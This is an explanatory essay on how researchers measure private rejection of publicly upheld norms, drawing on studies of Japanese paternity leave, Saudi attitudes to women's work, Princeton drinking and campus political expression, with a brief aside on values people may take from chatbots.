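# Measuring private rejection of publicly upheld norms

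## What it means to uphold a norm one rejects

People often follow a social rule they privately dislike because they think everyone else approves of it. Take an office worker in Japan whose wife is expecting a child. He has a legal right to paternity leave, his employer offers it, and he would like to take it. He does not apply, because he thinks other men look down on fathers who do. If most of his colleagues feel and reason as he does, the office ends up with an unwritten rule against paternity leave that hardly anyone there supports.

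Social scientists have studied situations like this for about a century, and measurement has been the hard part. The man behaves just like a colleague who sincerely believes that fathers belong at work. If a researcher asks his opinion, he may give the answer he thinks people want to hear.

Miyajima and Yamaguchi (2017), in *I Want to but I Won't*, used two online surveys to study Japanese men's attitudes to paternity leave. Fewer than 3 percent of eligible men were taking leave, although over 60 percent of men in their twenties to forties had said in a 2009 poll that they would like to. The first survey, in April 2016, covered 299 married male employees whose workplaces offered leave. On a scale from 1 to 6, the men rated their own attitude to paternity leave at 4.2 on average, above the midpoint, and the attitude of other men at 3.2, below it. They then rated, separately and on a 7-point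 scale, whether they would want to take leave and whether they would actually take it.

Of these men, 118 approved of leave but thought other men did not, and 103 approved and thought others did too. The two groups wanted leave about equally (4.7 and 5.0, a difference that chance could explain), but the men who thought others disapproved were a point less willing to take it (3.1 versus 4.1). A second survey of 425 men a year later showed the same pattern, even after the researchers adjusted for each man's tendency to give flattering answers about himself.

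This is suggestive, but the study did not change what the men believed, so those who expected disapproval may have worked in harsher offices and expected it correctly. The comparison is also mismatched, because the men guessed about Japanese men of their age in general, while the benchmark came from married employees on a crowdsourcing site, who may view leave more favorably than the rest. *Pluralistic Ignorance did not Prevent Paternity Leave in Japan in December 2021* (Kawamura and Totake, 2024) repeated the study with 222 employed men, after the circumstances of leave in Japan had changed a good deal. The men still overestimated how negative others were, but the mistake no longer reduced their willingness to take leave. So a false belief about others can be widespread without deterring anyone, and a researcher who finds one still has to show that it affects what people do.

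### Four quantities and four situations

A person's private attitude is what they think of a norm when no one who matters to them can find out. Their public expression is what they say or do about the norm when others can see. Their behavior is what they do in the matter the norm governs, whether or not others can see. Their second-order belief is what they believe other people think of the norm. The Japanese worker privately approves of leave, says nothing in its favor at the office, takes none after his child is born, and believes that other men disapprove of it.

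Behavior is also public expression when others can see it, as they can with leave, but a vote cast in a booth is not. Public expression can also go beyond compliance. Miyajima and Yamaguchi cite 2009 work by Willer and colleagues on people who criticize others for breaking a norm they themselves privately reject, and who would look to an outsider like the norm's firmest supporters.

The same public conformity can therefore come from quite different situations.

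| Situation | Private attitude | Second-order belief | Why people conform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | Favors the norm | Usually that most others favor it, correctly | They agree with it |
| Rejection, with a mistaken belief about others | Rejects the norm | That most others favor it, wrongly | They expect disapproval from people who in fact agree with them |
| Rejection, with a correct belief about others | Rejects the norm | Accurate, and often that most others reject it too | They fear punishment, or the cost of moving alone |
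| Internalized norm | Favors the norm, after once rejecting it | Usually that most others favor it | They have come to agree with it |

Researchers can use private attitudes to distinguish people who support a norm from those who reject it. To distinguish rejecters who misjudge their neighbors' views from those who judge them correctly, they also need to measure second-order beliefs, meaning what people believe their neighbors think, and compare these with accurate data on what the neighbors do think. This difference matters in practice because learning that most people dislike a norm may free rejecters who thought they were alone to stop upholding it, while the others already knew.

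Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can also move them from one row of the table to the next without changing their behavior. In *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, Miller (2023) gives the example of White American parents in the 1950s who thought it acceptable for their children to play with Black children but wrongly believed that most other White parents objected. Had they learned the truth, they might still have kept the children apart, because disapproval from even a minority of neighbors would have been unpleasant enough to deter them.

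Internalization means coming to hold privately a view that one first adopted under social or other outside influence. Researchers can tell an internalized norm from a rejected one by measuring people's present private attitudes. But none of the four quantities, measured today, can distinguish internalized support from support that was there all along, because in both cases people approve of the norm, say so even in complete privacy, and act on it. To distinguish them, a researcher would need a measurement from before the change or some other evidence of where the attitude came from.

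Miller points out that if people internalized every norm they wrongly thought popular, the mismatch between their own attitudes and their beliefs about others' attitudes would soon vanish, and surveys would catch only a small share of cases. He thinks this does not always happen. Some people instead support the norm publicly for years without accepting it, and become alienated from the group. But it is hard to estimate how often a norm wrongly thought popular becomes popular, because little evidence of the earlier mismatch remains once it does.

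### Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification

The psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality" of opinions in 1924, and in 1931 he and his student Daniel Katz renamed it pluralistic ignorance. Katz had surveyed college students about admitting racial minorities to their fraternities. According to Miller, most White fraternity members said they had no personal objection, yet most consistently voted to exclude minority applicants. The members who had no objection mistakenly believed they were outnumbered.

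The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman applied the idea to national opinion in 1975. He found that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. This offered one explanation for why segregation could outlast much of its support. White people whose views had changed went along with the existing order because they did not know that their neighbors' views had changed too.

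Researchers define pluralistic ignorance more or less strictly. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) uses the strict definition in its study of Saudi husbands: most people hold one view and wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. Other researchers apply the term to any systematic misjudgment of a group by its members. Suppose that 80 percent of a town's residents reject a rule and the average resident guesses that 60 percent do. Only the broader definition covers this case, because the residents underestimate the majority but know which side it is on. It would be odd to say that they keep quiet because they think most people support the rule.

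Pluralistic ignorance can also occur alongside false consensus, the tendency to assume that others think as we do. Both appeared in the Japanese surveys. Men who favored leave more strongly also thought other men favored it more, but on average, men still underestimated other men's support.

A group can misjudge its own views even when none of its members lie about theirs. Klofas and Toch (1982) found that the prison guards and prisoners with the most hardline views tended to appoint themselves spokesmen, which made each group seem more hardline than it was. News coverage can have a similar effect. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) suggest that if the media often report discrimination but seldom report the broad support for diversity, their audience will conclude that most Americans care little about diversity.

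People often do misrepresent themselves, though, and the economist and political scientist Timur Kuran built a theory on this. In his terms, a private preference is what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what they convey to others. His 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, in a passage included in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference."

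A person can falsify a preference without being mistaken about what anyone else thinks. A citizen who praises a dictator while knowing that the neighbors hate him too is engaging in preference falsification but not pluralistic ignorance. In practice the two reinforce each other, since everyone who hides a view adds to the evidence that leads others to misjudge the group. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe came as a surprise. People who hid their dislike of the governments made those governments look unshakable, even to one another, and opposition could grow rapidly once enough of them lost their fear.

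### Why a direct question can fail

Asking people directly about their private attitudes can produce sensitivity bias, which is error in a survey estimate that arises because respondents fear how others will react to their answers. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that this happens only when four conditions hold together. First, the respondent has an audience in mind, such as the interviewer, a spouse within earshot or the state. Second, the respondent thinks this audience could learn the answer, at least roughly. Third, the respondent thinks the audience would prefer a particular answer. Fourth, the respondent expects to suffer some harm, from embarrassment to prison, for giving a different one. If any condition is missing, a direct question may work well.

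People can also profess a norm they reject to protect their own self-image, even with no one else watching. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this motive from material costs and concern about reputation. Promising anonymity cannot remove it, and strong promises may even backfire by alerting people that the question is sensitive.

Survey answers can overstate or understate the truth. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74 percent of respondents reported voting when official turnout was 63 percent, although faulty memory and a skewed sample could account for part of the gap. People can also underreport bad conduct. In a Ugandan study that the *Atlas* covers, 85 percent of the firms that had evaded tax did not admit it. The direction of the error can even differ between people answering the same question, because people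 hide racist opinions in some circles and flaunt them in others. If half a sample overstates its views and half understates them, the average can be right even though many individual answers are wrong.

To estimate how much people misreport when asked directly, Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments, an indirect method described below, in 264 cases. The average gap was usually under 10 percentage points. In the corrected figures of *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, people asked directly underreported vote buying by 8.4 points and overreported support for authoritarian regimes by 14.2 points in studies that expected overreporting. Most researchers would have predicted that people conceal racial prejudice, but the gap there was indistinguishable from zero.

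These gaps measure sensitivity bias only if the indirect answers are more truthful than the direct ones, which is uncertain. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues know of only two studies that checked list experiments against records of what each respondent had done, and in both the direct question was more accurate.

Measuring private rejection of a norm also assumes that each respondent has a definite private attitude to hide or reveal. Blair and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It is reasonable for questions such as whether someone sold a vote, but less so for opinions people have hardly thought about, because they may make up an answer on the spot and give a different one next week.

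### Four methods

In a list experiment, respondents say only how many items on a list they agree with, and a random half see one extra, sensitive item. The difference between the two halves' average counts estimates support for that item without revealing any individual's answer.

Some researchers pay people for accurate guesses about what share of others hold a view. The perception gap is the average guess minus the true share, and it is only as reliable as the researchers' estimate of the true share.

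A third approach is to ask some respondents a question in private and others the same question in public. If the two groups answer differently, that is evidence that having an audience affects what people say, though the private answers may still leave out what people would rather not admit to themselves.

In an information treatment, researchers tell a random part of the sample what others really think, then compare that group's later choices with those of the rest. If the informed group chooses differently, their earlier beliefs about others were probably sustaining their behavior, unless the information also changed their own opinion of the norm.

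Researchers developed these methods for norms that people take from one another. People may now also take values from AI systems, for instance by asking a chatbot for moral advice. An AI-shaped value is one that a person holds or expresses at least partly because of exposure to such systems. Some people might repeat a chatbot's view of eating meat only because they suppose that everyone else has accepted it. They would be in much the same position as the Japanese office worker, and a list experiment or a round of paid guesses might reveal their private view. Others might have sincerely changed their minds. They would give the chatbot's view in private as readily as in public, so a list experiment would count them as supporters, whether or not they would still endorse the value on learning where they got it.

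## Saudi husbands and women's work: correcting beliefs and watching what people do

The Japanese surveys did not show whether men's beliefs about one another kept them from taking leave. Bursztyn and colleagues used an information treatment to answer a similar question about Saudi husbands and their wives' work. They recorded the men's private opinions, offered them a small but costly choice, and asked months later whether their wives had looked for jobs.

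In 2017 fewer than 15 percent of Saudi women aged 15 and over had a job. Under the custom of male guardianship, a husband commonly makes the final decision on whether his wife works. The law required a guardian's permission until 2011, and many employers kept asking for it afterward. Neighbors can easily see that a woman goes out to work, so a husband who doesn't object himself might still refuse because of what he thinks they would say.

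### Five hundred men in a Riyadh hotel

In October 2017 a survey company recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 from across Riyadh, all with smartphones and at least some college education. They came to a hotel in groups of about 30, over 17 sessions. The men in each session came from the same area and on average knew 15 of the other 29, so they were guessing about people whose opinions could plausibly matter to them.

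The researchers took steps to keep the men's answers private. Every other chair faced backward so nobody could read his neighbor's phone. The surveyors kept a sign-in sheet with names and phone numbers but never saw the answers. The researchers saw the answers but had only the last three digits of each man's number, which was enough to match his answers to a later phone call without learning who he was. They presented the session as a general survey about the labor market and mixed in questions on unemployment insurance and the minimum wage.

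Each man then said whether he agreed with this statement: "In my opinion, women should be allowed to work outside of the home." He also guessed how many of the other 29 men agreed. He did the same for a statement about women's right to work in "semi-segregated" workplaces, which have separate sections for men and women. The man with the most accurate guesses won a $20 gift card. The prize gave the men some reason to report their real beliefs about the others, but a fairly weak one, since each had one chance in thirty of winning $20.

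Of the 500 men, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The average guess was 63 percent, a perception gap of minus 24 percentage points, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low for their own session. The guesses also showed some false consensus, since men who supported women's work guessed on average that 18.7 of the others did too, while men who opposed it guessed 13.4.

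Bursztyn and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, but it does not fit their strict definition well, because the average man correctly thought that most of the others supported women's work.

This is awkward for the theory behind the study. In the model that Bursztyn and colleagues set out in their online appendix, each man weighs his own convictions, the income his wife would earn, and the approval of whoever sees his choice. Call the weight he puts on approval *a*, the extra income *y*, and the share of men he believes to be supporters *q*. A man who supports women's work will keep his wife at home only if

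*q* < (*a* − *y*) / 2*a*

Because *y* is positive, the right-hand side is always below one half. For example, if *a* is 1 and *y* is 0.2, supporters hide their views only when they think fewer than 40 percent of other men agree with them. A supporter who believes the figure is 63 percent would therefore let his wife work.

The appendix acknowledges the problem and suggests that the guesses stand in for some lower belief on which the men act. A later survey offers some support for this. When asked about 30 random residents of their neighborhoods, the men who had received no information guessed that only 44 percent would agree. But the model also assumes that one neighbor's approval makes up for another's disapproval. If disapproval hurts more than approval pleases, a hostile minority could deter a husband, as it could have deterred the White parents in Miller's example.

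### A gift card or a job service

After everyone had finished the first part, a random half of the men saw charts of how the men in their session had answered the two statements about women, while the other half saw no charts. All of them then read about a Saudi start-up that matches women with employers, and chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for the service. A wife who joined would get a weekly email listing jobs outside the home in her area. The researchers counted a man as signing up only if he supplied his wife's name and number.

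Among the men who had seen no charts, 23.5 percent signed their wives up, compared with 32.0 percent of those who had seen them. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.0, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 16. The information probably had some effect, but the experiment was too small to estimate its size precisely.

If false beliefs were keeping men from signing up, the charts should have had the most effect on men who had guessed too low. Sign-ups rose from 21.4 to 33.5 percent among men who had guessed the true number or less. Among the 126 men who had guessed too high, they went from 30.9 to 28.2 percent, a change that chance could easily explain. This pattern fits the theory, but the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

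Two-thirds of the informed men still took the gift card. Some of them may have had no use for the service, since 65 percent of all the men said their wives already had jobs. This surprised the researchers, who later learned that most of these women worked from home.

Between January and March 2018, surveyors phoned the men again and reached 381 who could be matched to their earlier answers. The table gives what the husbands reported.

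| Outcome | Men who saw no charts | Men who saw the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for a job outside the home | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Husband would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of the share of neighbors who agree | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in employment, where 14 of 190 wives in the control group worked outside the home, compared with 18 of 191 in the group whose husbands saw the charts. The confidence interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 3.5 percentage points to a rise of about 7.6. The study therefore does not show that the charts led more women to work outside the home, but it was too small to rule out a useful increase. The interview result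 also rests on few cases, with 2 wives in the control group and 11 in the other.

It is hard to tell whether the wives applied because their husbands' beliefs had changed or because more of them were getting emails about jobs. In the group that surveyors reached by phone, the informed men had signed up about 9 percentage points more often, and their wives had applied about 10 points more often. The emails alone could explain this only if almost every extra sign-up led to an application, which seems unlikely. Bursztyn and colleagues also cite the answers about driving lessons as a sign that the men's view of what others would accept had changed more broadly, since the lessons had nothing to do with the job service.

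The correction was only partial. The informed men had seen charts showing 87 percent support on average, but a few months later they guessed that 57 percent of their neighbors agreed. They may have thought the men at the hotel were unusual. Some may have told uninformed friends from the same session what they had learned, in which case the comparison between the two groups understates the charts' effect.

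### Women choosing between home and a mall

In early 2020 the researchers tested the information on women, this time during real hiring. A large Saudi survey company phoned women in its database and offered them a day's work interviewing people by phone from home for 200 riyals. In a second call, it gave 291 interested women the option of doing the same survey face to face in a shopping mall for 240 riyals, with transport paid.

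Before describing the jobs, the caller told every woman that the company supported Vision 2030, the government reform program that encourages women to work. The caller also told a randomly chosen half of them that 82 percent of young married Saudi men in a national survey agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home.

The information raised the share who chose the mall from 18 to 33 percent. According to the company's records, 15 percent of the uninformed women and 27 percent of the informed women chose the mall and then turned up for work. This is the study's best evidence about behavior, because it does not rely on self-reports and the women were making an ordinary decision about a job.

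What the information changed in the women's minds is less clear. The researchers did not ask them, before or after the call, what they thought Saudi men believed. Only 36 percent of the women were married, so for most of them the relevant man may have been a father or a future husband. The women would also be approaching men in the mall, and the information may have led them to expect a friendlier reception. All of these explanations involve beliefs about what men think, but only some involve stigma within a woman's own circle.

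### Whether the men meant what they said

The finding that Saudi men misjudge one another depends on the 87 percent having answered honestly. The researchers point out that sensitivity bias could distort the answers in either direction. A man might hide his support for fear that his neighbors would find out, or he might exaggerate it to seem modern to the people running the study.

To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national online survey of 1,460 married men aged 18 to 35 in early 2018. One group of 728 men counted how many of three statements about the labor market they agreed with, then answered the question about women's work directly. A second group of 732 did the same count with the statement about women's work added to the list. Support was 82 percent by the direct question and 80 percent by the list experiment.

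The two figures are close, but list experiments are imprecise. The article draws the confidence interval on a chart without printing its ends, so the following is an approximation. It depends on how much the men's counts varied, and a standard deviation of about 0.85 would be reasonable for three or four unrelated yes-or-no items. The margin of error is then

1.96 × 0.85 × √(1/728 + 1/732) ≈ 0.087

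or about 9 percentage points either way. That puts support somewhere between 72 and 89 percent by the list method. The direct figure has a small error of its own, and once that is included, the direct question could have overstated support by as much as 11 points or understated it by 7.

Blair and colleagues found that the average gap between direct questions and list experiments was usually under 10 points, so this check could have missed a bias of ordinary size. But a bias of that size would account for only part of the misperception. The men in the national survey guessed on average that about 57 percent of the others agreed, which would still be 14 points too low if true support were only 71 percent.

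The survey also tested whether the men expected other people to lie. One group guessed how many of the others had said they agreed, and a second group guessed how many would agree privately. The guesses were nearly the same, so the men did not seem to think that others were hiding their opinions from the survey.

Other surveys found similar levels of support. In the Arab Barometer, a regional opinion survey, 77 percent of Saudi men in 2010–2011 agreed that a married woman could work outside the home if she wished. Among men over 35 it was 74 percent, so most of the younger men's elders agreed too. In a national survey of 703 men in early 2020, 84 percent supported women's right to work, but the average guess at the level of support was 56 percent. Half of the men had to choose between two opposite statements, in case people were agreeing out of habit, and this made little difference.

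In the 2020 survey, 59 percent of the men said that their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed whether women should be allowed to work. Those who discussed it very often underestimated support by 4 points on average, compared with 40 points for those who discussed it very rarely. Men may misjudge one another because they rarely discuss the subject, or they may avoid it because they expect disagreement. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

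### What an information treatment identifies

The men were randomly assigned to see the charts or not, so the difference in sign-ups estimates the effect of seeing them. But the charts could have worked in ways other than changing the men's second-order beliefs, so the difference alone doesn't show that mistaken second-order beliefs had been holding the men back.

One possible explanation is persuasion, since a man who learns that nearly everyone around him approves of women working may decide that they have a point. The researchers did not ask the men for their own opinions again afterward, so they could not test this directly. The effect was about the same when they left out the 65 men who had originally been opposed, so it did not come entirely from converting opponents. But some lukewarm supporters may have become keener, or men who approved of women working in general may have become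 more comfortable with the idea for their own wives.

The charts could also have led husbands to infer from the widespread approval that plenty of firms were willing to hire women. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore asked the men what share of private firms had semi-segregated workplaces. The uninformed men guessed 54 percent on average, and the informed men guessed about 2 points more, a difference that chance could explain. Among the uninformed men, those who guessed higher were not noticeably more likely to sign up, once the researchers adjusted for their other beliefs. Beliefs about employers are therefore unlikely to explain much of the result, although the share of firms with such workplaces is only a rough measure of how many jobs are open to women.

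Finally, the men may have signed up because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. But signing up meant giving up $5 and sharing their wives' contact details, which is a lot to do just to be polite. Sign-ups also did not rise among the men who had overestimated support, though they had seen the same kind of charts and could have made the same guess.

Answers in the follow-up call are more likely to have been influenced by a wish to please the surveyor. The surveyor began by reminding the man of the earlier session and saying that the research was about new companies that offer jobs to Saudi women. Both groups heard this, but only the informed men had also seen charts about support for women's work, so they might have been more willing to report a job application or an interest in driving lessons. This is much less of a problem in the recruitment experiment. The extra information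 might have made some women think that the company wanted them to choose the mall, but they are unlikely to have spent a day there just to please the caller.

*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews economists' standard precautions for experiments of this kind, and the Saudi study took several of them. It measured the men's beliefs before giving anyone information, which also meant that both groups had been thinking about women's work when they made their choice. It kept the answers anonymous, put money at stake, and in the recruitment experiment observed behavior outside a survey.

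Some other precautions would have helped. Researchers can give the comparison group different true information instead of none, so that both groups learn something. They can ask about several related beliefs afterward to see what else the information changed. They can disguise the follow-up as an unrelated survey. They can also tell some participants what result they expect, to see how much people adjust their responses to please them. In Riyadh, asking the men for their own opinions a second time would have been the easiest addition and probably the most useful.

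### Which statement is the norm

The study's main question was whether women should be *allowed* to work. The researchers chose this wording to learn about views on women's right to work, not on whether working was a good idea in particular circumstances. But a man can think women should be allowed to work and still prefer that mothers stay at home.

Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, looked at both kinds of opinion. They surveyed 477 students (278 men and 199 women) at King Saud University in Riyadh three times during 2020. Each student gave an opinion on one of the two statements from the hotel experiment and on two of four others about mothers, children and competition for jobs. The students also guessed how male and female students at the university had answered, with a prize for accuracy.

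On the two statements from the hotel experiment, the students' results were much like the husbands'. Students of both sexes overwhelmingly supported women's right to work, and guesses that were far from the truth were all underestimates. The results for the other four statements were different. In the table, the "pro-work side" means disagreeing with a statement, except for the one about warm relationships, where it means agreeing. The opinions come from the first survey, and the guesses come from students in the third survey who had received no information.

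| Statement | Men on the pro-work side | Average guess for men | Women on the pro-work side | Average guess for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family life suffers when the mother has a full-time job | 14% | 20% | 23% | 35% |
| A preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works | 24% | 29% | 35% | 39% |
| A working mother can have just as warm a relationship with her children | 55% | 63% | 76% | 79% |
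| Men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | 41% | 20% | 69% | 56% |

86 percent of the men and 77 percent of the women thought that family life suffers when a mother works full-time. The students guessed these shares fairly well, and when they were wrong they tended to guess too low. Part of the contrast with the right to work could arise because people who are unsure guess toward the middle of the scale, a problem that also affects research on climate attitudes. That cannot explain the answers about scarce jobs, where the students guessed that 20 percent of men took the pro-work side and 41 percent did.

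Whether Saudis privately reject the norm against women's work therefore depends on how the norm is stated. Most of these students reject the view that women should not be allowed to work, and do not realize how many others reject it too. But many of them may well accept that mothers should put their families before a career, and they know that others do too. The data do not quite establish that they accept this second norm, because someone can believe that family life suffers when a mother works and still think that she should take the job.

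In the third survey, Alkhuzam and colleagues showed a random half of the students the true level of support for one of the two general statements. The information had no detectable effect on the students' own opinions about the other four statements, how likely they thought they were to work in the future, or how much they would pay for help writing a CV.

The information did change one belief about other people, in an unexpected direction. Students who had learned how many others supported women's work became more inclined to think that male students believed young children suffer when their mothers work. Their average guess for the share of men who rejected that idea fell from 29 to 21 percent, and only male students' guesses changed. Alkhuzam and colleagues suggest that the men may have been protecting a convenient belief, that mothers would stay at home and leave more jobs for them. They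 also consider whether people who think of society as conservative rely more on one reason for that view when they lose another, but they see no reason why only men would do this. The true figure in the first survey was 24 percent, so the guesses did not become much less accurate.

They also suggest why the information affected the husbands but not the students. Most of the wives in the hotel sample already worked from home, so perhaps their families had settled whether the wife should work and worried mainly about her being seen outside. The students had also just answered questions about family life, which may have made them think more about family concerns. As support, they note that the effect on the husbands came mainly from men without children. The charts raised sign-ups from 19 to 35 percent among childless men and from 25 to 31 percent among fathers. This fits their explanation,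 but there were only 126 childless men, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

A different kind of information did affect students' plans. Aloud, Al-Rashood and colleagues (2020), in *Information and Social Norms*, surveyed women at a large Saudi public university. Most of the women expected to work, but they underestimated how many of their female peers did too. A randomly chosen group was told about the labor market and their peers' plans. These women became more likely to expect to work, mainly because of the information about their peers. Also reminding some of them of their parents did not weaken the effect, but it steered them toward education and the public sector, which are more socially acceptable for women.

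The women in that experiment learned what their peers planned to do, while Alkhuzam and colleagues told students what others approved of. A young woman deciding on a career may learn more from hearing that her classmates intend to work than from hearing that they think she should be allowed to. But the two studies also differed in their samples and other questions, and neither tracked whether the students later took jobs.

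### After the reforms

It is hard to tell from national trends whether Saudi husbands corrected their beliefs about one another, because the country changed quickly around the time of these studies. Adamczyk (2025) reports in *Saudi Arabia has doubled the share of women in the workforce* that women's share of the workforce has doubled since 2015. But during those years the government also relaxed the rules that had kept unrelated men and women apart at work, which had been a major obstacle to hiring women.

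Women also gained the right to drive, but husbands may have tolerated less than they said they would. In the 2018 follow-up, most men in both groups said they would sign their wives up for driving lessons. *After women's driving was legalised in Saudia Arabia, did they gain autonomy?*, a commentary on a later experiment with free lessons, argues that once wives could drive, their husbands increasingly restricted them, often by letting them drive only with a chaperone. It suggests that many of these men were worried about what people would say. That would fit the findings from Riyadh, but a husband who wanted his wife at home would have behaved the same way.

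Men's beliefs about other men seem to have changed more slowly than women's employment. According to Alkhuzam and colleagues, the share of Saudi women working or looking for work rose from 17 to 23 percent between 2017 and 2019. In the national survey of early 2018, men guessed on average that about 57 percent of other men supported women's work. In the survey two years later, the average guess was 56 percent. The samples were not identical, but there is no sign that men had noticed how many others agreed with them.

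## Students in private and in public: drinking at Princeton and campus politics

Bursztyn and colleagues asked the Saudi husbands for their own opinions only once, so they could not see whether a man who wrongly attributes a view to his neighbors comes to share it. Prentice and Miller had looked for such a change among Princeton students in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), at a time when drinking was a conspicuous part of social life there.

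They began by asking 132 undergraduates how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits of students at Princeton, and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. On an 11-point scale, the students rated their own comfort at 5.3 on average and the average student's at 7.0. Women were less comfortable than men, but both sexes thought the average student was more comfortable than they were. The students also overestimated how much other students agreed with one another.

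In a second study, of 242 students, Prentice and Miller had some answer about themselves first and others answer about the average student first, to test whether students who had just rated themselves wanted to set themselves apart from others. The order made no difference. The students also rated their friends as more comfortable with drinking than they were themselves, but less comfortable than the average student.

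Besides question order, false uniqueness, the tendency to think oneself better than other people in general, could produce such a gap. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* distinguishes it from pluralistic ignorance. A student who considers unease about drinking a sign of maturity might claim more of it than he feels. The Society Pages, a sociology website, raises a similar doubt about surveys in which students report drinking less often than they think others do. Their guesses about others could be more accurate than their self-reports. Nobody keeps records of how comfortable students are with drinking, so inaccurate self-reports are hard to rule out at Princeton.

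### Men who came to agree

The third study followed 50 second-year students, half of them men, over a term. At the start, both men and women thought the average student was more comfortable with drinking than they were. By the end, the women's attitudes had not changed, but the men had become more comfortable. The gap between the men's own ratings and their ratings of the average student had mostly disappeared, and each man's own rating also matched his estimate of the average student more closely than before.

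So the men changed their own attitudes to fit a norm they had misjudged. A researcher who first surveyed them at the end of the term would have found them sincerely comfortable with campus drinking, with no sign of their earlier unease. A survey of people who have already come to share a chatbot's view would likewise miss their earlier views.

This is some of the most direct evidence that people internalize a norm they have misperceived, but it rests on 25 men, and nobody randomized what they believed. The men may have become more comfortable because they drank more as the term went on, or because they made friends who drank. Repeating the questions cannot by itself explain the change, since the women also answered them twice. Prentice and Miller suggested that drinking may be more central to men's social life, which would put men under more pressure to fit in.

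The fourth study used the university's unpopular ban on beer kegs on campus. Students tended to think they minded the ban less than others did. Those who felt out of step were less willing to protest and expected to attend fewer reunions after graduating. A student who liked the ban would have an obvious reason not to protest, but the answers about reunions suggest a weaker attachment to the university. It is unclear which came first, because students who already felt alienated may have assumed that everyone else thought differently.

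Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, came closer to testing cause and effect. Some entering students discussed how students misjudge one another's comfort with drinking, while others discussed how to make their own decisions in a drinking situation. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. This suggests that the imagined norm had been encouraging students to drink, but students who have heard that their peers worry about alcohol may also be more willing to tell a researcher that they drink little.

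### Campus politics with an audience

Students also misjudge one another's politics. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes a 1972 study by Korte at Vassar College, where students thought their peers were more liberal than they were. Korte blamed a vocal minority of very liberal students and faculty. Quieter students could add to this misperception if they adjusted their opinions when others were listening.

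To find out whether they do, Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, randomized the audience. The most recent round of the experiment took place in 2023 at the University of California San Diego, with 828 undergraduates in the main analysis. Each student first decided how much of a possible $100 prize to share with Athlete Ally, which campaigns to include transgender women in women's sports. One student would win the prize, and the researchers would carry out that student's decision.

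The students then rated their agreement with 15 statements from 0 to 10. Ten covered topics that were sensitive on campus, such as whether the government should pay reparations for slavery and whether professors should have to use students' preferred pronouns. The other five were placebos on less sensitive topics, including import tariffs and abolishing the penny.

Before the statements, the private group read that other students would see only aggregate results and that nobody, including the research team, would match their answers to their identities. The public group read that about 200 fellow students would see individual answers, and that they didn't need to give their names because the recruitment system already had them. The next screen showed the student's first and last name. Neither screen stated outright that the names would appear with the answers. In his plan for the experiment,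 *Political Correctness Part 1* (2023), Braghieri says he would actually share only anonymized answers. Students who read the screens closely may have felt less exposed than they would in a classroom.

Students in the public group gave answers closer to the side that their peers considered more acceptable on campus. In his online appendix, Braghieri combines the San Diego students with those from two earlier rounds at Santa Barbara, 1,699 in total. On the eight sensitive statements that all three rounds shared, having an audience shifted answers by 0.11 to 0.33 points on the 0-to-10 scale, or about 0.2 on average. The combined shift was roughly 0.11 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. Answers to the placebo statements shifted by 0.01 standard deviations, with the same standard error.

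The effect is small, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.2. In Braghieri's 2021 version of the paper, based on the first 320 students at Santa Barbara, the shift was 0.24 standard deviations. The calculations differ somewhat, but the effect seems to have been weaker in the later rounds, even though students saw their own names only in the San Diego round.

On all eight shared statements, the average private answer was already on the acceptable side of the midpoint. Students' average private ratings were 5.9 out of 10 for reparations, 8.2 for mandatory sexual harassment training and 3.4 for deporting illegal immigrants. Some students shade their opinions in public, but toward positions the average student privately favors, so these campuses don't look like places where most students privately reject the prevailing views.

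In San Diego, students who called themselves independents or Republicans did this most. This group includes independents who lean toward the Democrats. Democrats had less room to move on some questions. For example, their private agreement with allowing blackface at Halloween averaged 0.75 out of 10. But Braghieri found that the difference between the two groups was not greatest on statements where many Democrats were already at the end of the scale, so lack of room is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

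### What a listener can still work out

If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, a listener who knows this can simply correct for it. Readers of recommendation letters do something similar when they discount the praise. Braghieri uses a model to show when this correction fails. A student with private view π makes a statement *x* and gets

*u* = ς · *s* · *r* · E(π | *x*) − *c*(*x*, π)

E(π | *x*) is the view that listeners will attribute to the student after hearing the statement. In the model, a higher value earns the student more esteem. How much this matters depends on the topic's sensitivity (*s*), the share of the audience that will hear the statement (*r*), and how much that student cares about esteem (ς). The discomfort of misrepresenting oneself, *c*, grows as the statement moves further from the student's true view.

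If all students care equally about esteem, those whose real view is 6 might all say 7 and those at 7 might say 8, so a listener could recover their real views by subtracting one point. If some care a great deal and others hardly at all, an 8 could come from a student who cares little about esteem and means it, or from one who cares a lot and whose real view is 6. Listeners can't tell these two students apart, however well they understand the pressure.

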